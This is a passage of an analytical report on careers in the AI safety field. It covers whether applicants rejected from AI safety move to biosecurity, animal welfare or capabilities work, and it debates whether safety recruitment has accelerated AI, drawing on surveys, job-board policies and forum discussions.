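Even without such changes, a modest spillover would be too small to detect. Suppose 100 of the 1,850 respondents in 2024 had moved from AI safety to animal welfare, a serious loss for so small a field, and each had lowered their rating of AI risk by one point. The average would fall by 100 ÷ 1,850, or 0.054 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 0.058 points between samples of 3,000 and 1,850 people.

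### Changing priorities and changing jobs

In the 2019 results, the causes people worked on did not closely match the causes they considered top priorities. Mental health was one of the two causes least often considered a top priority, but it was the third most common cause to work on, ahead of global poverty. Some of these people presumably had health care jobs before they encountered EA, or found them easier to get than jobs in the causes they rated highest. AI risk ranked second both among the causes people worked on and among those they wanted to work on.

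A rejected applicant might therefore take a job in pandemic preparedness and still consider AI the bigger problem. That would be spillover, but the applicant would report no change of cause on the 2019 question. Conversely, a software engineer who read about AI risk and stopped donating to malaria charities would count as having switched from global poverty to AI, despite keeping the same job.

An experiment with career advice also suggests that people can change their career plans without changing their priorities among causes. Jamie Harris of Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, described it in a reply to *Research into people's willingness to change cause areas?* (Davis_Kingsley, 2021), a question on the EA Forum. His organisation had tested individual advice calls and an online course, both of which encouraged at least some participants to reconsider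 their choice of cause. Each changed some outcomes, such as career plans, but neither had a significant effect on attitudes, including priorities among causes. There was some sign that participants had moved in the opposite direction from the one intended, although this disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Harris considered the results weak evidence that it is hard to persuade people to change cause. Being rejected and losing a route into a field may affect people differently from receiving advice.

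Jobs may also influence priorities. Rethink Charity couldn't tell whether people who care about AI risk are more attracted to EA organisations, or whether people who want to work at those organisations adopt the priorities they expect to find there. If people adopt the priorities they expect employers to hold, growth in AI safety jobs would raise ratings of AI risk even while most applicants were being turned away. Rejected applicants who found work on farm animals might gradually come to rate animal welfare higher, so someone who changed jobs in 2025 might not change priorities until a few years later.

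### A survey that was proposed but apparently never run

The 2021 discussion also led a forum user who had replied to Davis_Kingsley to propose a survey on changes of cause in *Survey-Proposal* (2021). The user had concluded from a brief search that nobody had studied why people switch. The draft includes questions about which cause people had moved from and to, how long the change had taken, how often they had switched, what the main reason was, and whether factors outside their control had caused the change. A rejected applicant could mention the lack of jobs in answer to the last question, but had no opportunity to do so in answer to the 2019 question.

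Nobody appears to have published results from the proposed survey. The forum user planned to distribute it at a college of about 3,000 students, and perhaps at two others, and hoped for at least 50 responses. Even if the survey had gone ahead, it would have revealed little about AI safety, because few of those students would have applied for an AI safety role. One commenter doubted that people outside EA think of themselves as switching causes, arguing that someone who donates to a different charity has usually just found it appealing. The same commenter recommended about ten questions instead of the several dozen in the draft.

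Neither the proposal nor the 2019 survey includes a question on whether respondents applied for work in the cause they left. To detect spillover, researchers would need to ask all respondents whether they had ever applied for an AI safety role. Those who had would get the same questions about offers and jobs as in a follow-up of rejected applicants, and would also be asked which cause they considered most important when they applied and which they consider most important now. The answers about offers and jobs would be fairly reliable, but people may misremember their earlier views, and those who are happy in a new field may claim they would have chosen it anyway.

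These questions are short enough to add to the next EA Survey. If 2,000 people responded and one in ten had been turned away from AI safety, there would be 200 people to ask. If ten of them had moved to another cause because they had no offer, the estimate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 9 per cent. The survey would miss people who had left both EA and AI safety, so the same questions would also have to go to applicants rejected by fellowships.

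## Biosecurity and animal welfare as alternatives to AI safety

Biosecurity and animal welfare both hire people from effective altruism, but both have more applicants than jobs, which limits how many rejected AI safety applicants can move into them. Nobody seems to have counted the people who joined either field after failing to get an AI safety role. The available evidence covers how many jobs exist, who could do them, and a few people who have moved.

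### Vacancies and skills in biosecurity

About 160 people work full-time on biological threats to human survival, according to *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*. Its author works at the Centre for Effective Altruism, helping students find work on catastrophic risks, but wrote the post in a personal capacity. The post says the field's main constraint is a lack of people and that newcomers don't need a background in biology. Much of the work it describes is practical, such as stockpiling protective equipment, making indoor air safer, detecting new pathogens early, and preparing drugs and vaccines.

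The post asks for people who have worked in government or national security, run operations, founded something, or managed supply chains. An operations manager turned down by AI safety employers could do much the same job here. A policy specialist would have to learn a new subject and deal with different agencies, but would already know how laws get made.

Programmers can also move into biosecurity, though there are fewer openings for them. SecureBio, a non-profit building an early warning system for pandemics, used to tell interested software engineers that it didn't know when it would next hire any. It later advertised two software jobs that required no biology. The programmer who leads one of its projects learned nearly all of his biology on the job, but thinks this works only if enough colleagues are properly trained in it. Laboratory work is closed to most people from AI safety, and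 academic jobs mostly go to molecular biologists.

Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, counted the biosecurity jobs it listed in 2025 by required experience. His figures total 287 jobs, of which 144 were open to people with less than five years' experience and another ten to people at several levels. A young job seeker replied that many jobs labelled junior also accept senior candidates or ask for a doctorate, and that a young person without a doctorate would be competitive for five to ten of those listed at the time.

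Fellowships in the field can have similar requirements. Applicants to the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative need a graduate degree, a place on a doctoral programme or three years of relevant work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that 25 of more than 270 applicants got in for 2026, about 9 per cent. That is a higher acceptance rate than at MATS, but the fellowship is part-time and doesn't replace a job.

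Evidence on applicants per job is mostly hearsay. *Is biosecurity oversaturated?*, a question on the EA Forum, cites secondhand reports of 50 or more qualified applicants for each technical post. The LessWrong version adds that every listing the poster found on LinkedIn had at least 300 applicants, though such counts can include people who clicked on a job and never finished the application. But SecureBio has offered a large bonus for referring a successful candidate for an engineering post, which suggests it was short of suitable applicants. Biosecurity therefore seems to resemble AI safety, with many applicants for some jobs and too few for others.

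Pay in biosecurity is unlikely to deter someone who would accept a non-profit salary in AI safety. SecureBio's *NAO Head of Biosecurity Response*, an advertisement for a senior post that closed in October 2025, offered between $130,000 and $170,000. The field also has funding. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports more than 140 grants totaling over $260 million.

The number of jobs is a much tighter limit. MATS turned away 2,077 people in summer 2026. Even if they had filled all 144 posts open to less experienced people, only 7 per cent of them would have got one, and many other people wanted the same jobs. Biosecurity can't take in most of the people AI safety rejects, but even a group too small to matter to AI safety could help biosecurity a great deal. If 16 of the 2,077 joined the 160 people working on the worst biological threats, that workforce would grow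 by a tenth.

### Vacancies and skills in animal welfare

Animal Advocacy Careers lists between 600 and 700 non-profit jobs worldwide, apparently per year, or five to seven for each organisation. In *Five years of Animal Advocacy Careers our journey to impact*, it says that the number has stayed about the same since 2021, although it had expected growth. It lists only organisations that a funder or charity evaluator has vetted, so the count leaves out some jobs in animal charities.

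Spending grew over the same period. Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* reports $259.6 million a year for farmed animal advocacy across 211 organisations, about 30 per cent more than in 2021. Some of that increase must have gone on higher prices and salaries, and some of the organisations may not be on the job board. Animal Advocacy Careers blames the lack of new jobs on a shortage of money, which it thinks has worsened since the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor. Other obstacles are practical. For example, campaigns for cage-free eggs depend on official egg standards, which many countries don't have.

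If funding limits the number of animal welfare jobs, someone who moves over from AI safety often takes a post that another advocate would have filled, so the number of people working in the field stays the same.

Some animal welfare jobs would otherwise stay empty, though. People in the animal movement say that it is hard to find fundraisers, managers, lobbyists, senior campaigners and people who know populous countries where few animal charities work. Someone who has lobbied for AI regulation or managed an AI safety organisation might qualify for some of these posts, but negotiating with a supermarket about eggs takes experience that AI safety work rarely provides. People who are good with data can also find some work, although experience of training language models is of little use in most animal charities. *The impacts of AI on animal advocacy* features Thomas Manandhar-Richardson, who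 directs research at a think tank on alternatives to meat and is the lead data consultant for an organisation that promotes plant-based catering.

Animal Advocacy Careers has filled 105 posts in five years, about 21 a year. Most of the people in its best placements were already established in another career, so a recent graduate rejected by several AI fellowships would be an unusual candidate. A staff member there has guessed that hiring one more good person makes a large difference in fewer than 20 non-profit posts a year worldwide, though others might say 50.

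The organisation has therefore begun to point people to jobs in government, food companies and the media, and to well-paid jobs that let them donate. These paths can take many more people, including software engineers. An engineer who joined a frontier AI company's pretraining team and gave part of their salary to animal charities would have moved into both capabilities work and another cause.

### Changing subject without leaving AI

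Some people can work on pandemics or animal welfare and still work on AI. The larger of these two combined fields is AI-enabled biological risk. An AI model that answers laboratory questions or designs genetic sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and similar models could help others detect an outbreak or develop a drug against it. Researchers in this field test how much help models give and build safeguards into them.

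MATS has a research group on these problems. Its mentor, Byron Cohen, advises fellows on strategy, epidemiology and American research policy, and expects them to do the technical work independently, which suits people who already know machine learning. An applicant turned down by the other research groups might still get in through this one, though it doesn't help someone MATS has rejected altogether. Several other AI fellowships have started similar groups.

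Richard Moulange, for example, works in both fields. He has a doctorate in machine learning for biological statistics and now manages policy on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with him. There is no sign that he went into biosecurity because he couldn't find another AI job.

Some biosecurity jobs are also AI safety jobs, so counting everyone with "biosecurity" in their job title as having left AI safety would overstate the spillover. For example, someone who tests whether a chatbot would help a terrorist grow a virus is reducing harm from advanced AI. A researcher who moves to that work from studying how to detect deceptive models has changed subject but still works in AI safety. They would have left the field if they had moved to looking for new viruses in sewage, even if they used machine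 learning every day.

The field that deals with AI's effects on animals is much less developed. *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* (Xia and Taylor, 2025) explains that AI could make exploitative farming more efficient, or greatly reduce suffering by making new solutions possible. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Lizka and West, 2025) is based on about two days' work on what animal advocates should do about this. It found some promising ideas, but mostly ones that a researcher should look into first, and tentatively concluded that the field didn't yet need radical changes. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (Harris, 2025) leans more towards action, and suggests among other things that advocates might aim harder for immediate results. Neither position implies that there will soon be many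 jobs for people rejected by AI fellowships.

Animal charities also use AI in their ordinary work. An engineer who builds these tools may be very useful to them, but this work is animal advocacy and doesn't make AI safer.

### How job boards, courses and grants steer people

Many people use the same few job boards and courses to look for work in all these causes, so the organisations that run them can influence where a rejected applicant goes next. 80,000 Hours explains in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that its board no longer lists mid-level and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It still lists junior jobs in those fields, with slightly broader criteria than before, and plans no changes to its listings in biosecurity, nuclear security or building up EA. This confirms only part of a 2026 EA Forum comment, which said that 80,000 Hours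 had stopped listing mid-level and senior jobs outside AI. The board also links to others, including that of Animal Advocacy Careers.

The change continues a shift that began the year before. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI; roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) could plausibly arrive within a decade, and that time to influence it was limited. By July 2026 the board's manager thought AI that transforms the world could plausibly arrive within five years. The manager expects experienced people to do much more good in AI-related jobs, and argues that someone's fit for a type of job, such as operations or communications, usually doesn't depend on the cause.

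If that is right, people should be able to leave AI safety for another cause as easily as they can enter it. But 80,000 Hours now uses its job board mainly to encourage moves towards AI. It hopes people who take junior jobs in animal welfare or global health will later use what they learn to work on AI. An experienced professional who gives up on AI safety can still find biosecurity jobs on the board, but no animal welfare jobs at their level. It is too early to measure any effect on where people go.

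Before the change, about 88 per cent of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI, 4 per cent on a balance of jobs, and 8 per cent only or mostly on other jobs. This suggests that few users were dividing their search between AI and animal welfare. The figures are little evidence about biosecurity, because 80,000 Hours treats it as related to AI and may have counted clicks on biosecurity jobs in the 88 per cent. Clicks also depend on which jobs the board lists, and they don't show which users had already been rejected.

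Rejected applicants are usually advised to take a course from BlueDot Impact, which teaches defence against AI-enabled biological threats alongside AI strategy, technical safety, and governance. BlueDot also offers between $20,000 and $200,000 for new projects in either AI safety or biosecurity, and grants of the same size for people who leave their jobs to move into the field. BlueDot could therefore count how many people applied to it for AI safety and later received money for biosecurity.

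Coefficient Giving also recruits for AI safety and biosecurity together. More than 1,500 people applied for its grantmaker and senior generalist posts on global catastrophic risks, according to a rejection letter that a commenter copied onto the EA Forum. The letter said that the candidates who stood out had real experience of AI safety, biosecurity or related fields. Experience in one of these fields can therefore count towards a job that covers both. But there are too few of these posts to give many people rejected from AI safety jobs a way into biosecurity.

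Advice may take years to have an effect. Animal Advocacy Careers now regards the randomised trial of its online course and advice calls as a mistake. After six months, the two programmes had seemed equally promising. Over the following years, the organisation judged that advice had been a major influence on 7 of 26 career changes, compared with 5 of 41 for the course. These are judgements of its own programmes without a control group, so they are weaker evidence than a trial, but they are another reason to follow rejected applicants for years rather than months.

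### Known moves in each direction

The closest thing to a first-hand account of biosecurity as a fallback is an older comment by a forum user called EA applicant, who had applied for many jobs at EA organisations before moving on to other things within EA. The user thought that working in biosecurity almost anywhere, or learning machine learning through a master's degree, would be about as valuable as most of those jobs. The comment concerns EA organisations in general, so it doesn't show that a shortage of AI safety jobs caused a move. But this person did weigh biosecurity and machine learning as alternatives at the same time, and machine learning could have led to either AI safety or capabilities work.

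*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* mentions people from the traditional AI safety community who are considering work on AI-related biological risk. It also mentions many of its author's friends and collaborators who now work on biological risks or recruit people to do so, but it doesn't say how many of them came from AI safety or whether any had been rejected for AI safety jobs. ALLFED, which works in the neighbouring field of how to feed people after a catastrophe, reports that four of its former volunteers have moved into paid biosecurity work. It doesn't say whether they had tried AI safety first.

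At least one person has clearly moved from animal welfare towards AI. Sam Tucker-Davis has more than 15 years of experience in animal advocacy, including five as a regional manager for Vegan Outreach. He now runs Open Paws, a non-profit, and works on how AI systems treat the interests of animals, which combines AI with his original cause. An animal advocate who concluded that everything depends on making AI go well might go further and join the AI safety field itself.

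While people rejected from AI safety look for work in biosecurity, people from health are trying to enter AI safety. One commenter with more than 20 years in public health, a broader field than biosecurity, reported that several people in AI safety had called former government employees too rigid for the field. The commenter objected that public health workers constantly have to act on poor information. In the 2019 EA Survey, more people had moved towards long-term causes than away from them.

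Pivotal may already have the data for a better count, because it runs fellowships in both fields. It promised decisions on its 2026 AI fellowship by 22 May. Applications for its first biodefense fellowship, which required no experience in biology, closed on 2 June according to Pivotal's first announcement, or 7 June according to a second. Both fellowships last nine weeks, take place in the same London office and pay £6,000 to £8,000. Anyone rejected by 22 May therefore had at least 11 days to apply for a very similar fellowship in another cause.

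Pivotal could compare its two applicant lists and count the people who applied to the biodefense fellowship only after the AI fellowship had rejected them. Some would have applied late anyway, since many people wait until just before a deadline. Pivotal could estimate how common that is from the biodefense applicants who had never applied to the AI fellowship. If, for example, 60 per cent of that group applied in the last 11 days, compared with 80 per cent of those the AI fellowship had rejected, rejection probably prompted some of the extra applications. Pivotal would then have to find out how many of the rejected applicants got a place in the biodefense fellowship and still worked in biosecurity a few years later.

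## The closure of the Lightcone Offices and the charge that safety recruitment sped up AI

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong. In 2023 he closed an office he had opened for people drawn into AI safety, partly because he thought that recruiting people into the field might have sped up AI whether or not they found jobs in it.

### Why Lightcone closed its office

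Lightcone opened the office in Berkeley, California, in August 2021. It served people working on existential risk and members of the overlapping EA and rationalist movements. Rationalists gather around LessWrong and try to reason more clearly. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) estimates that 500 to 600 people used the office, including guests and people who came to parties. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, or roughly $1.4 million a year with staff time included. Three organisations had their main office there, and MATS fellows worked there too. The office closed on 24 March 2023.

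Ben Pace, who ran the office with Habryka, wanted to close it partly because looking after two sites took too much time and few of the people there started new projects together. He also complained that many newcomers to EA mainly wanted an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people, or had noticed how freely the movement gave out money.

Habryka doubted the community itself. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 had reduced his trust in it, but he had written down many of his doubts the month before. His argument went roughly like this:

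1. The office was worth running only if the community it served was making the world safer overall.
2. That community's ideas played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
3. People worried about AGI did a large share of the work towards it. Learning about the danger seems to have made people race to build AGI rather than hesitate.
4. Some safety research made AI easier to sell, which brought in more investment.
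5. Humanity's chances of survival improve if it has more time to prepare, so speeding AI up is harmful.

He didn't claim to know that the community had done more harm than good, but he thought it likely enough that he could no longer justify expanding the community so indiscriminately. He thought he would probably return to the work later.

All three companies existed before the office opened, so it can't have helped found them. Habryka was using the community's past to predict the effects of its future growth. One commenter objected that Lightcone could have kept out the people it distrusted. A reply from the Lightcone side said that the office was meant to support the EA community as a whole and that Lightcone couldn't decide alone who belonged to it, so doubts about the whole community counted against the office.

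Closing the office probably did little to slow the field's growth. Another commenter said that the organisations based there raised money from the same pool of funding for a new office within a few weeks.

### The movement's part in founding three companies

DeepMind's early history supports Habryka's claim fairly well. *Book Review*, a Substack review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*, describes how Shane Legg took his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI. There Legg introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to take superhuman AI seriously and later one of the best-known people warning about it. Yudkowsky then introduced both men to the investor Peter Thiel. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that Hassabis had spent a year preparing for his meeting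 with Thiel, won his interest by talking about chess, and eventually got an investment of about $2.25 million. Hagey (2025) writes in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky also inspired one of DeepMind's founders.

It is less clear that DeepMind would have failed without this help. A founder who spent a year preparing to meet one investor would presumably have approached others. But there were few to approach in 2010, and Thiel liked the company partly because hardly anyone else would have backed it. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of the same history, reports that Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. If other investors were that interested by then, DeepMind might have found funding without the introduction, but a couple of years later. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder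 of Skype who donates to AI safety work, is sometimes named as another early backer, but his fund missed the first round and ended up with only about 1 per cent.

The claim about OpenAI depends heavily on one social media post. On 3 February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, had helped DeepMind get funded, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) treated this as a retort to Yudkowsky's warnings that people like Altman were about to get everyone killed. Altman therefore had a reason to exaggerate. Later articles that repeat the remark, such as The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, add no independent evidence.

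Other evidence does support the same conclusion. In February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman published an essay calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hagey also describes conversations between Altman and Thiel about DeepMind's progress. If DeepMind's success helped persuade Altman to start a rival, the community influenced OpenAI both through its ideas and by having helped to fund DeepMind.

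Anthropic is the clearest case. A group of OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety left and founded it in 2021. Tallinn led its first large funding round, and FTX invested about $500 million the following year. Habryka described Anthropic's plan as doing a lot of capabilities research to have influence when AI becomes dangerous, and then being more careful than its competitors. He thought the plan could work only if Anthropic's leaders were trustworthy, which he felt unable to judge. If they weren't, the company would just add another competitor to the race.

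### How much sooner, and at what cost

Even if the community helped to found all three companies, other people might have built similar systems soon afterwards. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, someone asked Habryka whether he thought the community had brought AGI forward by more than a decade. The reply, presumably his, put the probability at about 3 per cent, because computing gets cheaper and somebody would have tried the same methods within ten years. If the price of computing halves every two years, for example, a training run that costs $10 million today will cost about $310,000 in ten years, which far more organisations can afford. Another commenter, who was angry about what had happened, estimated a speed-up of around five years, and neither commenter gave a calculation.

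The harm also depends on what people would have done with the extra years. This became the main disagreement in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving. Capacity-building is her term for field-building, which means recruiting, training and placing people in AI safety, and running the organisations that do so. Her team gave away more than $150 million for such work in 2025, so she was defending her own grants. A commenter argued that field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far if the three companies count as results of it, but wasn't sure they should count.

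Someone, apparently Bergal, replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with the wider effort to prevent AI catastrophes. On this view, powerful AI would not have arrived much later without the movement, but people would have been less aware of the danger and had less time for useful preparation.

Habryka largely agreed, which qualifies his 2023 position. He now considered it plausible, but not obvious, that field-building had been strongly harmful overall. He saw benefits in the movement's long public record of concern about AI and in the fact that people turn to it for ideas about what to do. He thought these might outweigh the harm from accelerating AI.

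This reply corrects a one-sided comparison, but it doesn't show that the benefits are larger than the harms. That depends on how many years the movement sped up AI by and how much better prepared the world is because of it, and nobody in the exchange tried to measure either. The reply also concerns the past, when the same writings inspired both founders of AI companies and people who wanted to restrain them, so nobody could have had one effect without the other, but funders deciding what to do next can choose between programmes.

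Habryka's main criticism in 2026 was that some field-building undoes the good that other field-building achieves. His rough test was whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. His own organisation, Lightcone, had already changed course in a similar way. It now runs Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley that charges for most things, hosts events for a wider range of people, and has 10 to 20 permanent residents. About a hundred people had more or less permanent access to the old office.

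Bergal's side also argued that field-building now speeds up AI much less than it used to. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman as saying that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. Persuading one founder or investor to take AGI seriously could make a noticeable difference then. AI companies now attract enormous amounts of money from people who have never heard of EA, and one more engineer adds little.

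Some people in the field think this underestimates the effect of a few unusual recruits. They argue that people who think independently about where AI is heading do more to advance it than those who work on AGI because it has become respectable. They cite Anthropic, which started far behind OpenAI and DeepMind and caught up. They think this was partly because its staff took ideas such as self-improving AI more seriously. If they are right, the average effect of another recruit may be small even though a few recruits have very large effects.

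### Ideas, research and people without jobs

AI safety recruitment could speed up AI in three ways. It could spread ideas that inspire people to found AI companies, produce research that those companies can sell, or train people who then find no safety role and join a capabilities team. Only the last results from a scarcity of safety jobs, and it plays almost no part in Habryka's argument.

The histories of the three companies focus on ideas and money. Safety jobs were scarce when Hassabis and Legg started DeepMind, but they wanted to build AGI and worked hard to raise the money for it. Nothing in the histories suggests they would have preferred to work at a safety organisation. Anthropic's founders already had jobs at OpenAI, some of them senior. More fellowships would probably not have changed either group's decision to start a company.

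Habryka's main example of commercially useful safety research is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train it to give the kind people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a step towards making AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. In October 2022 Habryka predicted that RLHF would lead to new products and bring a lot of money into AI research. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with RLHF, the following month, and by January he thought the method might have set off a race between Microsoft and Google.

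The money did arrive, but RLHF may not have been essential. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, argued in early 2023 that it mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Companies also had strong commercial reasons to make their chatbots useful, and would probably have found another way to do it. In that case, RLHF affected AI progress only by saving them time, perhaps just a year or so.

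Habryka suspected that the problem went beyond one method. A lot of alignment research looked to him much like capabilities research, and he thought researchers benefited from presenting it as both, because the alignment label earned them respect in EA and access to its talent. If he was right, creating more safety jobs could make the problem worse, because more people would be doing research that companies can use. The worry about scarce jobs implies nearly the opposite, that more jobs should help.

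His long list of doubts from October 2022 doesn't mention people who failed to find safety work. The closest item is his regret about excluding interesting but socially awkward people from the office. His third premise is that people worried about AGI did much of the work towards it. Those people could include some rejected applicants, but they would also include founders, people who preferred capabilities work, and people who joined an AI company because they thought they could make it safer. He gave no figures for any of these groups.

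Training and recruitment influence careers, according to a survey by the funder, Coefficient Giving. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded, most often a university group, and 15 people named Lightcone. The figures are probably too high, because Coefficient Giving ran the survey itself and found some respondents through field-building organisations.

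The respondents included employees of AI companies, but the published results don't separate safety staff from capabilities staff. If a university group deserves credit for someone who now tests models for dangerous behaviour, it also bears some responsibility for a former member who now works on pretraining. In an appendix on possible harms, Bergal lists misrepresenting important ideas, putting off potential supporters and giving power to the wrong people, but not training people for capabilities work, which a commenter named as their main concern.

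One reply to this commenter used invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a fellowship sends 500 people into each kind of work, capabilities staff grow by 5 per cent and safety staff by 50 per cent. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This helps if safety depends on the ratio, but the benefit is less clear if safety depends on how many years remain before AI becomes dangerous, because the extra 500 capabilities researchers shorten that time. Another commenter objected that some people counted as safety researchers make today's models easier to control without helping much to control far more powerful ones, and so may mainly help companies move faster.

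In the same discussion, a MATS representative roughly estimated that it would take about 100 new capabilities researchers to cancel out the benefit of one typical new safety researcher, though ten wouldn't be unreasonable. MATS alumni in safety outnumber those in capabilities eight to one, so the harm from the capabilities group would be 1/800 of the benefit from the safety group on the first estimate, and 1/80 on the second. The two would be equal only if one capabilities researcher did as much harm as eight safety researchers did good.

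These are guesses by an organisation with an interest in the result, and they apply to the median researcher, while Habryka's argument is about founders. A fellowship could look excellent by this calculation and still do more harm than good if one of its several hundred graduates started a company that greatly accelerated AI. But someone who can raise enough money for such a company usually has other options, and is unlikely to have founded it because a fellowship rejected them.

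### Mechanize

Mechanize is a more recent case of people leaving an organisation close to AI safety to work on capabilities. Its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, had all worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and has received money from Coefficient Giving. They announced the company in April 2025. It builds simulated workplaces where AI models can practise tasks such as writing software, and its long-term aim is to automate all work. Building them is clearly capabilities work, because AI companies use them to make their models more capable.

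A shortage of safety jobs doesn't seem to have played a part. All three had research jobs at Epoch, which Besiroglu had co-founded. They justified the company by the economic growth and higher living standards they expected automation to bring, and described its potential market as everything the world's workers earn, roughly $60 trillion a year. None of them appears to have said that they wanted a safety job and couldn't get one.

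It is also debatable whether Mechanize's three founders left AI safety, since Epoch's research is used for many purposes and McAleese counted only some of its staff as safety researchers in 2022. Critics of Mechanize could still argue that donors worried about AI risk had paid for expertise that the founders then used to speed AI up. That would be a reason for funders to look more closely at what researchers want to achieve. More posts would not have helped, because the three would presumably still have left to start Mechanize if Epoch had had twice as many.

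## The dispute over advertising jobs at frontier AI companies

In 2023 the 80,000 Hours job board included product and engineering jobs at frontier AI companies. Critics objected that this sent people worried about AI to work for the companies they were worried about.

Remmelt Ellen objected to the listings in an email to 80,000 Hours in May 2023, and publicly the following February in the discussion of Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024). The post argues that even safety researchers do more harm than good at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, because their methods help the companies sell AI and their presence makes the companies look responsible. Ellen's narrower complaint about the job board was that some of the jobs did not even focus on safety, and had titles such as prompt engineer, IT support and senior software engineer. The board described its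 jobs as handpicked to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems, and users could go straight from a listing to the employer's application page. Ellen guessed that more than half of the users knew little about the possible harms, and asked for a link to 80,000 Hours' own cautions beside each listing.

80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs, for a software engineer on a "human data" team, because it looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the advertisement first listed on the board. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the organisation's advice on AI companies, defended the other listings. He said the organisation listed such jobs mainly because working at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers.

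The advice he was defending, which 80,000 Hours published in June 2023, relied heavily on career capital, meaning the skills, connections and credentials that help someone do more good later. 80,000 Hours argued that people early in their careers have little effect on the world, so they should care more about what a job teaches them. It thought that work that broadly advances AI capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many such jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might even help. It had also asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to capabilities work. The eleven who answered disagreed with one another. An applicant rejected by every safety organisation could therefore find respectable reasons on the site for joining a capabilities team.

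### The job board's present policy

80,000 Hours became more cautious about advertising OpenAI jobs in 2024. That spring, several senior safety researchers left OpenAI, reportedly in part because the company had not given them the computing power it had promised. The public also learned that OpenAI had used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. An EA Forum user then argued that 80,000 Hours should stop listing OpenAI jobs. 80,000 Hours kept OpenAI on its job board but limited the listings to information security and direct safety work. Barnes, the job board's manager, had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, but still considered these jobs worth doing. In the note beside the listings, 80,000 Hours had previously said that it recommended specific positions at OpenAI. It now said only that it posted them.

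One commenter questioned who would benefit from even these listings, since anyone who could do important safety work at OpenAI has already heard of the company. The commenter argued that a listing mostly sways undecided people, by lending OpenAI the reputation of 80,000 Hours. This is a good argument against promoting the company in general, but a weaker one against listing particular jobs, because someone who knows OpenAI well may still not know which of its vacancies concern safety.

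80,000 Hours also rewrote its advice. Koehler (2024), introducing the new version on the EA Forum, wrote that events since 2023 had made the organisation more concerned about working for frontier AI companies. The original said that "many" jobs there had high potential to reduce risk, but the current text of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) says only "some" do. It states that the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly make the company more successful and speed up AI. It advises readers to avoid research on more powerful models, as well as product, marketing, sales, personnel and operations jobs, unless they have great trust in the company's leaders. This advice excludes most of the jobs Ellen had complained about.

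Barnes has since said that the board's policy is not to list capabilities jobs at frontier AI companies. It also doesn't list a harmful job on the grounds that a conscientious person would do less harm in it than someone else. 80,000 Hours listed 30 jobs at OpenAI in March 2026, all in safety, policy or security, and told users that it recommended almost no other jobs there. In July 2026, it announced that it was narrowing the board's listings in other causes. The announcement doesn't mention frontier AI companies, so this policy apparently still stands.

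The policy is hard to apply because 80,000 Hours normally spends less than a minute on each vacancy when it already knows the employer and the type of job, and it has to rely on descriptions the companies write themselves. Barnes defended one OpenAI listing partly by pointing to the company's description of its alignment team. A critic replied that OpenAI had broken commitments before, and that it used the word "alignment" for work that mostly improved its current products.

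In June 2026 *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* advertised a senior product management job in cyber safety at OpenAI as a way to have a direct impact and build skills. The job is ambiguous because 80,000 Hours tells people to avoid product jobs, but keeping AI models from helping criminals break into computers is a safety purpose.

Job boards also list only some of the available jobs. Barnes estimates that employers in the EA movement fill more than 80 per cent of their senior roles without advertising them publicly. If frontier AI companies advertise a larger share of theirs, an experienced person who relies on job boards could easily conclude that these companies are the main place to work on safety.

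### How people who want safety work end up in capabilities

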